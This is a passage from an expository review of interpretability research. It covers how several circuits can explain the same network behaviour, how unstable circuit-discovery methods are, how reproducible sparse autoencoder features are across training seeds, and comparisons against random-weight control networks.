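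*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a less literal standard, under which two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Whether two interpretations meet this standard depends on the chosen level of abstraction. For example, the two rewritten XOR formulas count as one interpretation if a mapping may label a unit's high activation either 0 or 1.

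Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples, because no one can check every possible network. They create variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit for the task, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. After the best linear conversion, they check whether a model's hidden states are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model. Their score, congruity, is 0 if the model's own variant is always closer and 1 if it is closer only half the time.

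As a test, they wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 networks for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its elements. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On a language task for which earlier studies had reported different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia models, average congruity was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

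The method can therefore detect broad differences between algorithms without a description of either algorithm. But it needs a circuit to start from, because the variants change only what is outside that circuit. If a model has several equally good circuits for the task, the score may depend on which one the researcher uses.

### Larger networks and several tasks

Méloux and colleagues found that larger networks had more explanations. When they widened both hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. The search skipped circuits that kept most of the network, so the true number of interpretations is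 higher.

Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations for each gate. The decline was statistically significant up to four gates, with no clear change beyond that. This is probably because a network that computes more gates has fewer spare units. Language models perform a huge number of tasks, so results from single-task networks may overstate the ambiguity in language models. But language models also have vastly more units, which increases the ambiguity.

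For a more realistic case, Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It has two hidden layers of 128 units, followed by three layers of three units and a single output. They could enumerate circuits only in the small final part, where they found 3,209. Any valid circuit for the earlier part can be joined to each of these, so if the earlier part has at least one, the whole network has at least 3,209.

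The condition always holds trivially, because the complete earlier part reproduces itself exactly. But this argument yields only circuits that differ in the last few units. It shows that adding a large network in front doesn't remove the ambiguity at the end, but it doesn't establish how many explanations there are of how the first layers recognize a digit.

### Whether a useful explanation has to be unique

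Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher may not need a unique explanation if theirs predicts the network's behaviour or helps to control it. This argument is strong when the goal is prediction on ordinary inputs, because all four gates in the table above predict the output correctly for every input.

The choice between the two explanations matters for control. Suppose an engineer wants to reverse the output by changing P. This will work if the output unit computes "not P", but it will have no effect if the unit copies Q. Two explanations can therefore be equally useful for one purpose but lead to opposite decisions for another.

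In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the distinction between prediction and control to sort interpretability claims by the evidence they need. If a probe on one layer predicts whether a model will refuse a request, this shows only that refusal can be decoded from that layer. If changing the activations leads to more refusals, this supports a causal claim about the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism. Claims about what would have happened on a particular prompt under an untested intervention are even harder to support.

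Joshi and colleagues also argue that whether an explanation is unique depends on the available interventions. A magnetized and an unmagnetized iron filing look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, a set of experiments narrows the possible explanations to those that fit the results, and new kinds of experiment can distinguish among them. Joshi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which quantity they want to know, which interventions they used and which alternatives remain. They see this as a complement to the pragmatic approach because it helps predict when a method that works on a test set will also work elsewhere.

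Méloux and colleagues also discuss stricter criteria. In their experiments, preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to dismiss a candidate. They think it is more promising to require that an explanation account for all of the network's internal states and give a causal justification for leaving out any component. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more varied interventions when several pathways can each produce the behaviour, and a narrower class of explanations when many flexible models fit the same data. Removing tests can't rule out any explanations, because every explanation that passes the full set also passes any subset of it.

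### Two circuits with little overlap in GPT-2

Listing every circuit in a language model is impossible, but a researcher can search for a second, different circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this in GPT-2 with a standard task called indirect object identification. The model is given a sentence that introduces John and Mary and stops just before naming the person John hands a drink to. It should prefer "Mary" to "John" as the next word.

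Their circuits consist of connections between attention heads and other components, and each circuit has to perform the task with all other connections set to zero. The researchers use gradient descent to choose which connections to keep, while the model's weights stay fixed. After finding one circuit, they search again with an added penalty for reusing its connections.

Both circuits in the main example chose the right name every time. One has 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, out of roughly 32,500, and they share 96. Dividing the number of shared connections by the number that appear in at least one of the circuits gives an overlap of 4.1%. On eight other tasks, two accurate circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%.

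This is strong evidence against the assumption that only one small part of the model can perform the task. Chen and colleagues also conclude that both circuits are active in the intact model, but their results support this less clearly. Removing the first circuit leaves 93% of the second one's connections in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, which is about chance, so the second circuit is not an independent backup. The search is also a form of training, since it chooses among an enormous number of combinations, and it could assemble a working circuit that the intact model doesn't use in that form.

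The circuits also seem to share a common core. Across 20 searches with the overlap penalty, 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Random circuits of the same size would almost certainly have had no connection common to all of them. These 11 connections alone gave the right answer in over 90% of cases. Three of them, forming a path from the input through one early component and one attention head to the output, did so in 86.7%.

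Chen and colleagues argue that even this core is not essential. Removing any one of its three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, though removing any two reduced it to about 31%. When they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks, they found small working circuits without any of the three connections. But for both orders together, no circuit they found without the core exceeded 80% accuracy.

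Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to choose the right name with circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for all tokens. The lowest overlap between two runs was 6% under the first criterion and 34% under the second, so the stricter criterion narrowed the choice of circuits considerably but still allowed different ones.

### Unstable methods for finding circuits

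Differences between circuits can also come from the method. Chen and colleagues found that one popular algorithm returned different circuits when they changed the order in which it examined the attention heads within a layer, even though the heads are numbered arbitrarily. Another algorithm gave different results when they changed only the names in the input sentences.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) traces such variation to three steps that most methods share. These methods estimate how important each connection is for each input, average the scores over a limited dataset, and keep the connections above a cut-off. The scores differ between inputs even when researchers calculate them exactly, and the cut-off magnifies small fluctuations. If a method keeps the top 1,000 connections, a tiny change in the average can replace the one in 1,000th place with the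 one in 1,001st. The usual overlap scores count this swap as heavily as losing the most important connection, so the most important connections may stay the same even when the overlap is low.

Better methods can remove some of this variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces CEAP, a method that found circuits with equal or higher overlap than an established method did when the researchers drew new examples from the same distribution. CEAP's circuits reproduced the models' behaviour about as well as the established method's, so any higher overlap did not come from choosing irrelevant connections. The study also found that sentences built from different templates activate distinct circuits. A dataset that mixes templates could therefore make a method look unstable when the model in fact processes the sentences differently.

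*Certified Circuits* (2026) achieved even higher stability in image classifiers by combining results from many random subsets of the dataset. Over 40 repetitions with different random seeds, the overlap averaged 97.3% across 100 image classes.

An explanation can be highly stable without being unique. Similarly, rerunning an oscillator network from the same starting angles can't show that it has only one stable state. Finding alternative circuits requires a deliberate search, like the one Chen and colleagues ran.

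The level of detail also affects how stable a circuit appears. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for individual examples in five language models. Circuits made of whole components were similar across examples of one task, but also across unrelated tasks, because they contained largely the same feedforward blocks. Circuits made of single neurons differed between tasks, but also varied between examples of the same task. So a coarse description can be repeatable because it leaves out what distinguishes one task from another.

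### Matching the features of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders raise the same questions about features. An autoencoder calculates a list z of feature strengths from a hidden state h and then reconstructs h from that list:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Each feature has an encoder direction (a row of W₁), which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder direction (a column of W₂), which the feature adds to the reconstruction. The function σ sets most strengths to zero. In the common TopK design, it keeps only the k largest. Training starts from random weights and minimizes the reconstruction error.

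Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights, using the same language model and the same data in the same order. Because the numbering of features is arbitrary, they had to match the features of two autoencoders before comparing them. They found the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities were at least 0.7.

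Autoencoders with 131,000 features for the language model Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features. Autoencoders with 32,768 features for a smaller model, Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Training more autoencoders recovered some of the missing matches, but even with nine, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and this description was accurate in an automated test. Its closest available counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only one autoencoder could therefore miss features that are easy to understand.

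The threshold matters because similarity is a matter of degree. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°. Suppose one autoencoder has two features at 0° and 90° in a plane, and another has them at 45° and 135°. Each feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with its match in the other autoencoder. Both features count as shared at a threshold of 0.7 and neither does at 0.75, although the two pairs span the same plane.

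In practice, the choice of threshold is less arbitrary than in this example. Paulo and Belrose found that most feature pairs in Pythia-160M were either clearly similar or clearly dissimilar. The exact percentages still depend on the threshold, and they are hard to compare between studies that match features in different ways.

### What stable and unstable features contribute

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured stability for each feature separately. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. For a feature i in one autoencoder, they estimated its probability of reappearing as

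pᵢ = (number of other autoencoders with a decoder direction whose similarity to feature i is at least 0.7) / 95

They call a feature stable if pᵢ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable. The average probability was about 0.75, well above the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found in Pythia-160M. The difference may be partly due to the different language model and partly because this measure ignores the encoder directions.

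The stable features carry most of the useful information. Removing some of them from the reconstruction made both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions from the reconstructed hidden state much worse. Removing four times as many unstable features had little effect. Unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface details. Automated descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable features but only 11% of stable ones.

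The individual directions of unstable features rarely reappear across runs, but the directions that best summarize one autoencoder's unstable features also account well for those of the others. In the plane example, this corresponds to finding the same plane each time but different axes within it.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with known features. They placed 80 features in general directions of a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but the features they learned in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. This arrangement can therefore produce the observed pattern, but they don't claim that it accounts for every unstable feature in GPT-2. The unstable features in GPT-2 also share a region much larger than a plane, with an effective dimension of about 60% of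 the hidden space, compared with 80% for the stable ones.

These results help to separate the tool's instability from genuine ambiguity. With more training data, the share of unstable features fell at first, so some of the variation came from insufficient training. The share then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. If the remaining features lie in a region that several sets of axes describe equally well, more training would not favour one set. Paulo and Belrose offer a more general explanation: the autoencoder's loss has many local minima. Some of these may be slightly worse solutions than others.

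The type of autoencoder matters too. The table compares four types at similar sparsity, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2. "Explained variance" measures reconstruction quality.

| Type of autoencoder | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on feature strengths | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
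| TopK | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The network is the same in every row, so the differences must come from the tools. No single row shows how much ambiguity there is in GPT-2. The most stable type also leaves the most variance unexplained, so it isn't necessarily the best.

### Comparison with random networks

Neither instability nor plausibility is enough to tell whether an explanation describes something real. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four problems that can occur separately: an estimate may be noisy, every explanation of the chosen type may fit badly, several may fit equally well, or the researcher may have measured something other than what the conclusion is about.

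The paper proposes comparing each finding with what the same method finds in networks that lack the relevant mechanism, such as copies with random weights. Suppose B random copies yield scores, and r of them are at least as high as the trained network's score. The p-value is then

p = (r + 1)/(B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Other controls keep more of the trained network, for example by randomizing only one block or rotating the hidden states of one layer, and each tests a different claim. If a probe works equally well after one block is randomized, the information it reads doesn't depend on what that block has learned.

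Gerasimov and colleagues made this kind of comparison by training autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, leaving most unstable across seeds, but automated tests still rated many of the features' descriptions as accurate. Someone checking only the descriptions would have missed the instability.

A circuit that passes such a test may not be unique, because two different circuits can both score far better in a trained network than in any random copy. For this reason, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit equally well, or at least saying that the reported one belongs to such a set.

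### Making features more repeatable

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on the autoencoder's squared weights to make its features more stable across seeds. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia-70M from three random seeds and counted only live features, meaning those whose encoder and decoder directions still roughly agree. The penalty raised the proportion of live features shared across seeds from under 2% to about 35%.

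In the version Jedryszek and Crook studied most closely, the penalty reduced the number of live features from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. They suspect that the penalty helps mainly by finding a suitable dictionary size. They did not compare it with an ordinary autoencoder of about 1,700 features, which would show whether the penalty does anything else.

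Adding a surviving feature's direction to the hidden state changed the generated text in the expected way in 13.0% of trials, compared with 6.3% for features trained without the penalty. This comparison excludes features for which an automated method failed to produce a valid description, including 115 of the 300 sampled from the penalized autoencoder.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the features of several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary of the usual size from the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed the hidden states almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder. This training also made some features less stable, which suggests that less repeatable directions help with reconstruction.

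Neither remedy shows that the repeatable features are the ones the network uses. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to report stability across seeds and to present a set of features as one valid approximate decomposition. They explain that different combinations of features can produce the same hidden state when the features' directions are too similar, and that this similarity is probably unavoidable in large language models.

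Barez and colleagues also describe recent work in which developers fine-tune the language model together with its autoencoder and force the features' directions to be nearly perpendicular, so that each hidden state has only one decomposition. The features then describe the fine-tuned model, so a researcher who wants to explain the original has to show separately that the two models work in the same way.
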